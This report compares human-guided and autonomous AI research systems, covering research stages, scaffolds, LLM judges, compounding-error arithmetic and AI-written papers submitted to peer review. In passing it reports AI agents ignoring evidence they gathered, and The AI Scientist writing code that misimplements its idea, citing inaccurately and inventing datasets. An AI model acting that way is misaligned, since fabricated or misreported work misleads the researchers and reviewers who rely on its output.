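# Human-guided and autonomous AI systems for scientific research

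## Research stages and who decides at each

AI systems for scientific research can search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and draft papers. An end-to-end system goes from a topic or question to a finished paper without any human decisions along the way. A co-scientist system does part of the research while people set the problem, choose among its proposals or check its output. Researchers disagree about how much human direction good research still needs, and at which points.

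King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces efforts to automate research back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, and follows them through Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics. Each of these systems worked in one narrow field. Language models can draft hypotheses, code and prose, so developers can now try to automate the whole research process in many fields. Which decisions people should keep has therefore become a practical question.

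### The six stages

This report divides a research project into six conventional stages: choosing the problem, reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing results, and writing up. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) also uses six, but it starts at the literature review, includes the choice of problem in "idea generation" and has no separate stage for analysis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses ten stages, and *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses three. Keeping problem choice and analysis separate helps show who was in charge, because a person may control either one while a machine does everything in between.

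Even a small machine-learning project involves many decisions. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) documents one that an AI system carried out, from first idea to manuscript. The project was about compositional generalisation, the ability of a neural network to handle new combinations of parts it already knows, such as an arithmetic expression that joins familiar numbers and operators in a new way. A graduate student doing the same project would have faced the same decisions.

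Choosing the problem means deciding which feasible question deserves the time. Reading the literature means deciding which earlier work counts as closely related and whether anyone has already tried the idea. The hypothesis must be specific enough to be proved wrong. This project's hypothesis was that a network generalises better if training penalises abrupt changes in its internal representation from one symbol of a sequence to the next. The modified training therefore minimises L + λR instead of the ordinary error L, where R grows with those abrupt changes and λ sets how heavily they count.

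The experiment involves the most decisions, and nearly all are small: which data to use, which type of network, what value of λ, how long to train, how often to repeat the run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and when to stop. Some of these decisions change the research question. The original plan included established test sets and a translation task, but the finished study used synthetic arithmetic expressions, which tested the same hypothesis more narrowly.

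Analysis means deciding whether the gap between two sets of runs is larger than the normal variation between seeds, and whether the training and test data share examples. If the penalty appears to do nothing, it also means deciding whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. Writing up means deciding which claim the evidence supports, which runs and figures to show, and whom to cite. A writer who leaves out the failed runs changes the finding, so this stage is more than clerical work.

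### Models, agents, scaffolds and judges

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly computing the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. The model answers one prompt and stops. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, the model alone has no memory between calls and can only output a request to use a tool, which other software has to execute.

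That other software is the scaffold. It gives the model its instructions, tools, memory, roles and order of work. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which repeatedly plans a step, uses a tool, takes in the result and acts on it. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the part that shapes what the model works from and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the two words as synonyms. The broad sense, which covers both parts, is enough for comparing research systems, since a change in either part can change the research.

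The AI Scientist, an end-to-end system from the company Sakana AI and university partners, illustrates what a scaffold does. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental loop of its later version. A language model writes a plan and a Python program, and the scaffold runs the program. If the program crashes, the scaffold stores the error message and marks the attempt as buggy. If the program finishes, the system plots the results, and a model that can process images criticises the plots. The scaffold then picks several attempts to extend in parallel. It sometimes picks a buggy attempt to repair, and otherwise picks the most promising of the rest. The loop continues through four phases: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which test how much each component contributes.

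Another language model decides which attempt looks most promising. A language model that scores papers, code or ideas in place of a human reviewer is called an LLM judge. It can guide a run in progress, as it does here, or score finished work. The AI Scientist also has a judge for finished papers. This judge receives the manuscript and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It generates five independent reviews, merges them in the role of a senior reviewer, and returns scores and a verdict of accept or reject.

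An LLM judge differs from a verifier, which is a procedure, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a physical measurement, that determines whether a system's answer is right. Anthropic describes automatic checks in code as fast and reproducible but brittle, and human experts as slow and expensive but the standard for quality. LLM judges can grade open-ended work that code cannot, and Anthropic advises calibrating them frequently against experts when the work is research. Without that calibration, a high score does not establish that the work is good.

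### Where people enter

People can set the problem, intervene during the run, choose which outputs to keep, and check the final claims.

When people set the problem for an autonomous system, they usually also make choices that shape the run, even if nobody intervenes after it starts. The first version of The AI Scientist started from a human-written code template that already reproduced a standard training run, and its ideas were variations on what the template could do. The later version needs only a theme, but its prompt lists ten example datasets, and its builders fixed the four phases, the one-hour limit on each experiment and the rules for stopping.

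An intervention is a human decision or correction during a run, and systems differ widely in how they allow for one. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by their main channel for human feedback. In the largest group, people comment only on the finished product. Other systems pause between phases. *Position* includes Google's Co-Scientist in this group, because it generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses while scientists steer between rounds. Others present a plan for criticism before acting on it, or ask for approval at every step. A few let people interrupt at any time, such as FreePhDLabor, where a person's correction is stored in the agent's lasting memory and affects its later work.

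Choosing among outputs seems like a smaller intervention, and developers often don't count it when they call a system autonomous. In the project on compositional generalisation, people did not intervene during the run, but they were involved at the other three points. The researchers supplied the theme of a workshop on negative results, and the system returned about twenty ideas. They rewrote the prompt to ask for applied topics and received about twenty more. From these they picked three. The system ran each idea through the whole pipeline several times with different seeds, and the researchers kept the manuscript they thought best for each idea. They also checked that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors before submitting anything.

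Yamada and colleagues, in their 2025 account, do not count this as human involvement in the science, because nobody edited the code, the figures or the text. The 2026 paper adds that without the filtering the same papers would have appeared, along with others and at greater cost. As a claim about who wrote the chosen paper, this holds up. It says little about how dependable the system is. Suppose each run has a probability p of producing an acceptable paper, and the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

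1 − (1 − p)^k,

which for p = 0.1 and k = 20 comes to about 88 per cent. Anthropic calls this quantity pass@k and contrasts it with the probability that all k runs succeed, p^k, which for the same numbers is practically zero. A poor system with a good selector can therefore look strong. The selector also has to recognise the good paper among the bad ones, and in this project people did that. The 2025 account is open about the limit: the aim was to find out whether the system could produce one paper that survives review, and the researchers left its success rate for later work.

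Checking the final claims is a separate task from selecting a manuscript. Selection requires only a ranking, and the best of ten manuscripts may still be wrong. To check the claims, somebody has to read the code, rerun the experiment, look up the references or test the hypothesis in a laboratory. The two tasks overlap in practice, as they did when the researchers made correct code a condition for submission, but a study that reports only the selection does not show whether the paper's claims are true.

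Systems that run autonomously normally still depend on people before and after the run. Emami and colleagues find that in systems that automate the full pipeline, humans remain "initiator and final evaluator". Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 had at least one disclosed point of human input, such as a topic, a template, a baseline paper or approval of each step. Public descriptions can be much vaguer. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, as written "with varying levels of human input", so readers can't tell whether people chose the topic or rewrote the analysis.

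### Families of systems

Several surveys each grade autonomy on a single scale, and their grades conflict. Ding and colleagues place The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 because its results feed into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, alongside Google's Co-Scientist, because people keep the authority to verify and accept the work. Both placements are defensible because the scales measure different things. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, even the highest level includes a person who periodically inspects the report and adjusts the plan. The labels are also hard to apply consistently. When a second coder graded ten systems for Ding and colleagues using only abstracts, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level for only five.

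The table shows who typically decides at each research stage in five families of systems: end-to-end systems, co-scientist systems, robot scientists, self-driving laboratories and literature agents. A robot scientist forms hypotheses, tests them with laboratory robots and revises them in a closed loop, meaning that the results of one experiment determine the next without human intervention. A self-driving laboratory also closes the loop, but an algorithm picks each experiment, usually to optimise a stated property such as the yield of a reaction, and there may be no explicit hypothesis. Literature agents retrieve papers, rank them, extract findings with their sources and draft a synthesis. The entries for the laboratory systems follow King's definitions. "System" means that the machine's output determines the next step and nobody has to confirm it.

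| Family | Choosing the problem | Reading the literature | Forming hypotheses | Designing and running experiments | Analysing results | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end systems | People set the theme; system picks the question | System | System | System, usually in software | System | System |
| Co-scientist systems | People | System | System proposes; people choose | People, sometimes with the system's help | Shared | People; system may draft |
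| Robot scientists | People | People supply the background knowledge | System | System | System | People |
| Self-driving laboratories | People set the goal and the limits | Mostly people | Often none; system updates a predictive model | System, within the limits | System | People |
| Literature agents | People | System | Outside the task | Outside the task | System, for published findings only | System drafts; people revise |

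Individual systems do not always fit these categories. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials, draws on knowledge from the literature, and Robin, a biomedical co-scientist system, has an agent for data analysis. In cells marked "system", the system also decides less than the label suggests. King points out that people have largely settled the instruments, the materials, the permissible actions and even the language of possible hypotheses before a present-day system starts. For example, a robot may choose every experiment from a list that a chemist wrote.

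The first column varies least because people set the problem in every family, if only as a broad theme. Existing systems therefore offer little evidence about what would happen if people did not set the problem.

### What counts as a better outcome

Whether human direction improves research depends on how improvement is measured, and studies use at least five measures. The most demanding is whether the claims are true, which takes a verifier, a replication or a careful audit to establish. A second is novelty. Ding and colleagues distinguish ideas that judges rate as new from ideas that turn out to be new and correct when tested. The AI Scientist's novelty filter discards ideas that resemble papers in a literature database, so its results depend on which papers the search retrieves. A third is acceptance by peer reviewers, which depends on the venue and on what reviewers have time to examine.

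Cost and speed are the remaining two, and they are easy to measure badly. A system may finish a paper overnight and leave a week of checking to somebody else, in which case the saving depends on whether the study counts that week. Emami and colleagues propose a simple way to keep both sides in view. For a team of humans H and agents A they write the overall utility as

U(H, A) = CA(H, A) − CD(H, A),

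where CA is the team's advantage over its best member working alone, and CD is the cost of working together, including messages, coordination and mental effort. They call it a toy model, and nobody can yet read off its terms for a real laboratory. It does show why a guided system that beats an unguided one has not yet made the case for collaboration: the person might have done as well without the machine.

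King recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance, since a system working within narrow limits may make an important discovery and an independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work. The five measures are also best reported separately. If one study finds that human guidance raised review scores and another finds that it had no effect on the accuracy of the claims, the results are compatible, and averaging them would obscure both findings.

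## Theoretical arguments about where human judgment is needed

People doubt that research can run without human direction for different reasons, and each reason implies that different stages will fail. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that AI systems already work as co-scientists but that their design rules out autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They object to how developers train and deploy today's language models, and they do not expect larger models and better scaffolds alone to fix the problems. They do not claim that an autonomous AI scientist is impossible, and they accept claims of autonomy in mathematics.

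Their running example is the search for a solid-state electrolyte, a solid that carries ions between the electrodes of a battery in place of the usual liquid. A good one conducts ions well, remains stable in use, and can be produced in volume. No single quantity that is easy to compute captures all three requirements.

### Four gaps in current systems

Machine-learning methods need a numerical score to optimise and plenty of data in a convenient format, so projects that use them tend to focus on problems that offer both. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. In the electrolyte case, a generative model such as MatterGen can propose materials for whatever property the user specifies, but chemists still have to decide whether conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease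 of manufacture is limiting the field. Bisht and colleagues also cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that the range of topics narrowed as scientists adopted AI. People chose the problems in that research too, so the finding counts against AI use in general as much as against autonomy.

The second gap is in the training data. Published papers leave out much of what a laboratory knows, such as which synthesis routes for garnet-type electrolytes produce unwanted phases that the protocol doesn't mention, or which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample. They also leave out most failures, including whole families of materials that several groups have tried and dropped. Two studies cited by Bisht and colleagues provide good evidence that failures carry information. In a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished failed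 syntheses picked better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did. In work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues on predicting reaction outcomes, the correlation between predictions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.49 when the training data had the same excess of successes as the published literature.

These results fit less well with the claim that the gap is inherent, because better data closed part of it. Even synthetic failures can help. Toniato and colleagues, whom Bisht and colleagues also cite, had only 22 successful reactions of the kind they wanted to predict. Reinforcement learning on those and 748 synthetic negative examples raised a model's accuracy from 52.9 to 58.6 per cent, although ordinary training worked better with 220 successes. Tacit skill is harder to supply as data, because an experienced researcher may notice that a curve has the wrong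 shape without being able to explain how. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, also describes records of research workflows as notably absent from training data, but presents this as a fair assumption rather than a measurement.

The third gap comes from preference training. After a model has learned from text, developers adjust it towards the answers that human annotators prefer, which measurably reduces the variety of its output. Annotators who know the electrolyte literature will probably favour the materials they know, so the model's suggestions may cluster around familiar families such as LLZO and NASICON. A critic in the scaffold can only rerank ideas that the model has already produced. Bisht and colleagues tested twelve models and found that hypotheses from different developers' models closely resembled one another. This fits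 their argument, though a shared literature could produce the same resemblance without preference training.

The last gap is in evaluation and feedback. Many scientific benchmarks score single answers, so a high score for predicting conductivity is weak evidence that a system can take a candidate material through synthesis and measurement. Suppose a new material conducts far worse than the simulation predicted. A researcher would ask whether the simulation ignored resistance at the boundaries between crystals or assumed the wrong mechanism of ion transport. A system that optimises a fixed score may discard the material without learning anything about the simulation.

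Benchmarks can also reward answers that don't depend on the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents questions about single-cell biology with data files in which the evidence was intact, withdrawn or reversed. Claude agents were 95 per cent accurate on the intact files and answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly with no data. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent when Zhang and Li gave credit only to agents that also reacted when the evidence was withdrawn and followed it when it was reversed. On ten gene tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent. Prior knowledge of the genes had apparently kept the agents from following the data in some runs.

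### Objections and replies

Bisht and colleagues respond to the objection that better models and scaffolds will close these gaps by citing *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). That study shares two authors with their paper and covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The reasoning ability of the underlying language model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the analysed runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent.

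This answer is more convincing as an objection to relying on better scaffolds than to relying on scale. If the model's reasoning ability largely determines success, a better model should do better, and the three models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) date from 2024 and 2025. The case against scaffolds is also limited because the study compared only two general-purpose designs. The most useful evidence for Bisht and colleagues' argument is that the stronger models retrieved knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately but reasoned in much the same way. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also labelled the reasoning steps.

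In the study, agents ignored evidence more often in workflow tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (82 against 60 per cent). Yet they did better on the workflow tasks. Ignoring evidence seems to do less damage when the steps to the solution are already known.

Another objection is based on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which searches for stable crystals. Bisht and colleagues reply that in both cases people defined the problem, set the criterion for success and interpreted the results. They add that independent experiments had made only 736 of GNoME's 2.2 million predicted structures by the time of publication. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't separate structures that failed in the laboratory from those nobody tried to make.

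Bisht and colleagues accept that human scientists are biased too, but think AI systems should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals criticise and replicate one another's work. If AI systems converge on the same ideas, asking a second system provides less correction than asking a second laboratory. They also reject the suggestion that the co-scientist label will become a formality as systems improve. They expect human involvement to decrease only in the parts of research where developers have dealt with these gaps.

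Builders of the systems reply, more practically, that they can supply much of what is missing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) concedes that language models lack tacit knowledge, but describes three remedies. Scientists can write "skills", short instruction files that pass on their methods to an agent. Laboratories can give agents access to old notebooks, which may well record failures, and automated laboratories can return physical results. These are serious answers to the lack of recorded failures and physical feedback, but they are less convincing on tacit knowledge, because a skill file can contain only what its author can put into words. People also still have to write the skill files and decide which notebooks to trust.

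### The cost of checking

According to Bisht and colleagues, all four problems get worse when detecting a system's mistakes takes a lot of time or resources, or when a test can reveal only part of the answer. In mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) can accept a result or report a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the measurements.

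If one in a hundred of a system's proposals is right and the check never errs, finding a right one takes a hundred checks on average. Run one after another, these take less than two minutes at one second each, but more than eight years at one month each. An expert who can raise the share of right proposals to one in ten saves a minute and a half in the first case and seven and a half years in the second. On this argument, when checks are slow, human judgment is valuable mainly for choosing what to test.

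Google DeepMind takes a similar view of the bottleneck. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them remains slow and expensive in most fields, so the gap between ideas and validated ideas is widening. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and biomedicine, where tests are slow and often only partly informative. The review proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results.

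Even fields with good verifiers contain claims that those verifiers don't cover. Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, from formal proof at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Executable tests and physical measurements fall in between, and expert judgment is sixth. One system can rely on several tiers at once. A proof assistant may confirm a proof without settling whether the formal statement matches the conjecture the mathematician had in mind, and an equation may fit new data without being the true physical law. Ding and colleagues warn that a sound check on one claim often makes the next seem more credible than it should. It therefore makes more sense to ask which claims need human judgment than which fields do.

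In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems in which the AI decides and people correct it from systems in which people decide and the AI assists. They argue that automation suits well-defined tasks and that human intervention matters most where nobody has defined the task or nobody can. Well-defined tasks are usually part of less defined ones. Identifying interactions between drugs, for example, is fairly well defined, but it is part of medical diagnosis, which isn't. Similarly, in research, predicting the conductivity of a given compound is a narrow task within the much vaguer one of finding a useful electrolyte. Natarajan and colleagues do not test their conceptual argument.

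The result of a well-defined task is often quick to check, but not always. For example, whether a compound conducts ions above a stated threshold is a clear question, but answering it may take months. Natarajan and colleagues' argument suggests that a system could work on it with little help, whereas the argument from checking suggests that an expert should still screen the candidates. Self-driving laboratories can help decide between the two arguments, since they pursue a stated property through slow physical tests.

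### Compounding error

An end-to-end system also has to get every stage right in the same run. If the six stages succeed or fail independently, with reliabilities p₁ to p₆, the probability of a sound paper is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Even if each of six stages is 90 per cent reliable, together they produce a sound paper only 53 per cent of the time. This idea has a precedent in economics in Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor on the model.

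Suppose a person checks a stage and repairs a share c of its errors. The stage's reliability then rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use c = 0.7.

| Stage | No checks | Checks on the three weak stages | Checks on the three strong stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Reading the literature | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Forming hypotheses | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
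| Designing and running experiments | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Analysing results | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Writing up | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Probability of a sound paper | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The same number of checks more than doubles the success rate in one case but barely changes it in the other. Autor's corollary also holds: as some steps become more reliable, the remaining human contributions become more valuable. Checking the strong stages raises the success rate by about four percentage points if the weak stages go unchecked, but by about ten if people check those too.

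The calculation assumes that stages fail independently, but the same language model often does the work at every stage, so its failures may fall on the same projects. If they coincided completely, the probability of a sound paper without checks would be 0.70, the reliability of the weakest stages, instead of 0.28. However, shared weaknesses make automated checking less effective, because a judge built on the same model may miss the errors it needs to catch. Stages also influence one another. A failed experiment can expose a bad hypothesis and send the project back a step, while a flawed dataset can spoil an otherwise careful analysis. The calculation also treats every error as fatal, although a paper that overlooks a minor reference can still be sound.

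Checking AI's work also takes time, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can favour longer stretches of autonomy. In its economic model, a firm lets AI carry out several consecutive steps and a person verifies only the last output. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chain's chance of success, but giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint. A firm can therefore benefit from giving AI a step that people do better. Data on how businesses use AI fit the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This pattern describes how organisations divide up work, but not how good the output is.

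In research, the usefulness of a final check depends on how much it can catch. In the example above, one check on the finished paper would match the three checks on weak stages if it caught and repaired about 46 per cent of the faulty papers. Demirer and colleagues assume that verifying the end of a long chain takes no more effort than verifying its last step. This assumption is doubtful for a scientific paper, because an error may lie in code or discarded runs that the text doesn't show.

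### Predictions

The arguments lead to several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Systems that choose their own questions will favour those that are easy to score, and experts will find more fault with the importance of the work than with its execution.
- Human help will improve laboratory projects more than computational ones, and the difference will shrink when agents have records of failed experiments.
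- Hypotheses from several AI systems will cover less ground than hypotheses from the same number of researchers, even if judges rate the individual ideas equally highly.
- Agents with high benchmark scores will often keep a hypothesis after their own results have contradicted it.
- Autonomy will succeed most often where a machine can cheaply check the whole claim. Where tests are slow, people will add most by choosing which candidates to test.
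- Human effort at weak stages will raise the share of sound papers more than the same effort at strong ones, unless a single check at the end catches most of the errors.

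## AI-written papers in peer review

The most widely reported evidence for autonomous research is that AI-written papers have passed peer review. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences usually judge a manuscript without rerunning its experiments, so their approval means the paper looks competent to people in the field. The system's share of the credit depends on what people did before review and how many other manuscripts they set aside.

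### From idea to manuscript

Yamada and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) describe the two main versions of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's end-to-end system. Version 1 starts with an experiment from a human-written template, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and adds variations of it to an archive of ideas. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the system's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To filter ideas for novelty, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and adjusts its queries as results come in.

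Version 1 plans up to five experiments for an idea and runs them in order. A coding assistant called Aider edits the program. If a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. Each experiment can last up to two hours. The system writes notes on every result in a journal, which it uses to plan the next experiment and later to write the paper.

Version 2 needs no template. It first drafts each idea as a short proposal, like a paper's abstract, and searches the literature while drafting. It also replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search, in which each attempt is a node and its repairs and improvements branch from it.

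The four phases of the search have different stopping rules. The first ends when a basic prototype runs, and the tuning phase ends when the training curves settle and the program works on at least two datasets. The main experiments and the ablation studies continue until the computing budget runs out. After each phase, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next, so an early misjudgement can affect all the later phases. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds, and others calculate means and standard deviations from the repeats.

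Version 1 writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. Version 2 drafts the whole manuscript directly, then revises it several times. The system searches for works to cite over 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each one. In version 2, a model that can process images also checks whether the figures match their captions. A complete run of version 2 takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

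Ordinary software can detect a crashed program or a document that does not compile. Judging whether the experiment tests the stated hypothesis is harder, and within the system only language models do it.

### The Automated Reviewer

The last step is the Automated Reviewer, the LLM judge that merges five reviews into a verdict. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing scores about 50 per cent. The Automated Reviewer scored 69 per cent on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 per cent on papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training.

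Yamada and colleagues took their human benchmark from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees' decisions matched with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from a different conference. The errors also differ greatly, despite the similar averages.

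| Judge | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The human committees were strict and rejected many papers that their colleagues had accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. This leniency is a serious weakness when most submissions are poor. Suppose that one in twenty AI-generated papers deserves acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept more than half of all the papers, and only about 8 per cent of those accepted would deserve it.

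Its scores may still be useful for comparing systems. Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher when The AI Scientist used newer language models and when it could make more experimental attempts. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. But newer models also write more fluently, so a judge that rewards polished prose would produce a similar trend.

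*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which describes Sakana AI's next system, provides some evidence that the scores reflect more than prose. It compares the Automated Reviewer's scores with the measured performance of the method in each paper, using 70 runs on five research tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44, so performance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the scores. Lange and colleagues treat the score as a stand-in for how reviewers would see a paper, not as evidence that its science is correct.

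### The workshop test

Sakana AI and its university partners also submitted AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on the limitations of deep learning and on ideas that did not work. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

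The team submitted three papers. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists their scores:

| Subject of the paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to improve compositional generalisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Why deep learning struggles to detect crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| How mislabelled data affect a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

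The first paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and, by Sakana AI's count, above 55 per cent of the human-written papers. The team then withdrew it, as agreed before the test began, so the organisers never made a final decision. They told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could, in theory, still have rejected it.

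In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues call the three manuscripts fully autonomous. But people had selected them from a larger pool, so the reviewers' scores don't measure the quality of a typical run.

The result is modest even for selected papers. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main ICLR conference. If three papers each had an independent 70 per cent chance, about two would be accepted on average, and one or none would be accepted about 22 per cent of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore compatible with average submissions, and also with much weaker ones, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying acceptance rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t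 ready*, pointed out that a mediocre graduate student could do as well at such a workshop.

The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged that none met the standard of the main conference. They seem to have become stricter about the workshop standard. In 2025 Sakana AI thought all three papers might meet it, but in the *Nature* article the team concluded that only one did.

Some of the flaws were obvious to anyone who knew the subject. One paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network for sequences, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, which introduced it. More generally, Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that implements the main idea incorrectly, weak methodology, inaccurate citations, and duplicate figures. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that some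 of the ideas seemed truly creative but that the system struggled to carry them out. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript can easily miss the more serious faults, such as invented datasets. Undark reports that Nihar Shah and colleagues found such datasets in their own tests of the system.

The savings in time and money are clearer. Clune estimates that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for around $140, while Schneider thinks a graduate student might need a semester for a first workshop paper. Clune's estimate excludes the time the researchers spent reading candidate manuscripts and checking code.

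The *Nature* article reports no further submissions to human reviewers. Its other evidence of improvement comes from the Automated Reviewer, so the claim that the system can pass human peer review still depends on one paper.

### Carl, Zochi and The Agentic Scientist

Other companies reported similar successes in 2025, with different amounts of human work. Autoscience Institute submitted four papers from its system Carl to ICLR workshops, which accepted three. The papers went to Tiny Papers, a track for short contributions. Sakana AI, a competitor, points out that this track has lower requirements than most workshops and that the published reviews of Carl's papers recommended rejection on average.

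AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reports that Autoscience's staff told Carl to continue or stop at certain stages, corrected citations and formatting, and copied text by hand from models that Carl could not call directly. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and improved the language. Before submission, they reviewed every line of code, reran the experiments and checked that the ideas were new. According to AI News, the signals to continue or stop saved computing power and did not influence the details of the research. They are still interventions, because a person who stops weak projects early raises the average quality of those that finish.

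An improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length paper that an ICLR workshop accepted. Autoscience limited its edits to citations and formatting, according to *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025). The company also cites its acceptance rate, three of four papers, as an advantage over Sakana AI's one of three. These rates cover only seven papers judged by different standards, so they cannot show which system is better.

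Intology's system Zochi passed a much harder test when a leading language technology conference, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), accepted Zochi's paper about security weaknesses in language models for its main proceedings. ACL (2025) reports that the main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions that year, or about one in five. Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper* puts the paper's final score in the top 8.2 per cent.

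Intology says that people gave Zochi only a general research area, and that the system chose the specific question, designed the method and ran all the experiments. People then made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected minor errors. They also reviewed the paper several times, checked all the results and code, and wrote the reply to the reviewers. Such a reply can affect the outcome by clearing up misunderstandings and defending the methods. Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently" is therefore too strong. The paper better supports the claim that the system can do most of the research for a publishable result, at least once. Intology submitted only this paper because it considered the contribution valuable enough, and it does not say how many projects it passed over.

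Sakana AI followed its own workshop test with a more collaborative project. The artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted a paper that researchers had produced with a development version of The Agentic Scientist. Lange and colleagues present the paper as the work of human authors who used the system as a tool. The paper is about error diffusion, a way of training neural networks that sends one overall error signal to all the units. The standard method, backpropagation, instead calculates how much each connection contributed to the error.

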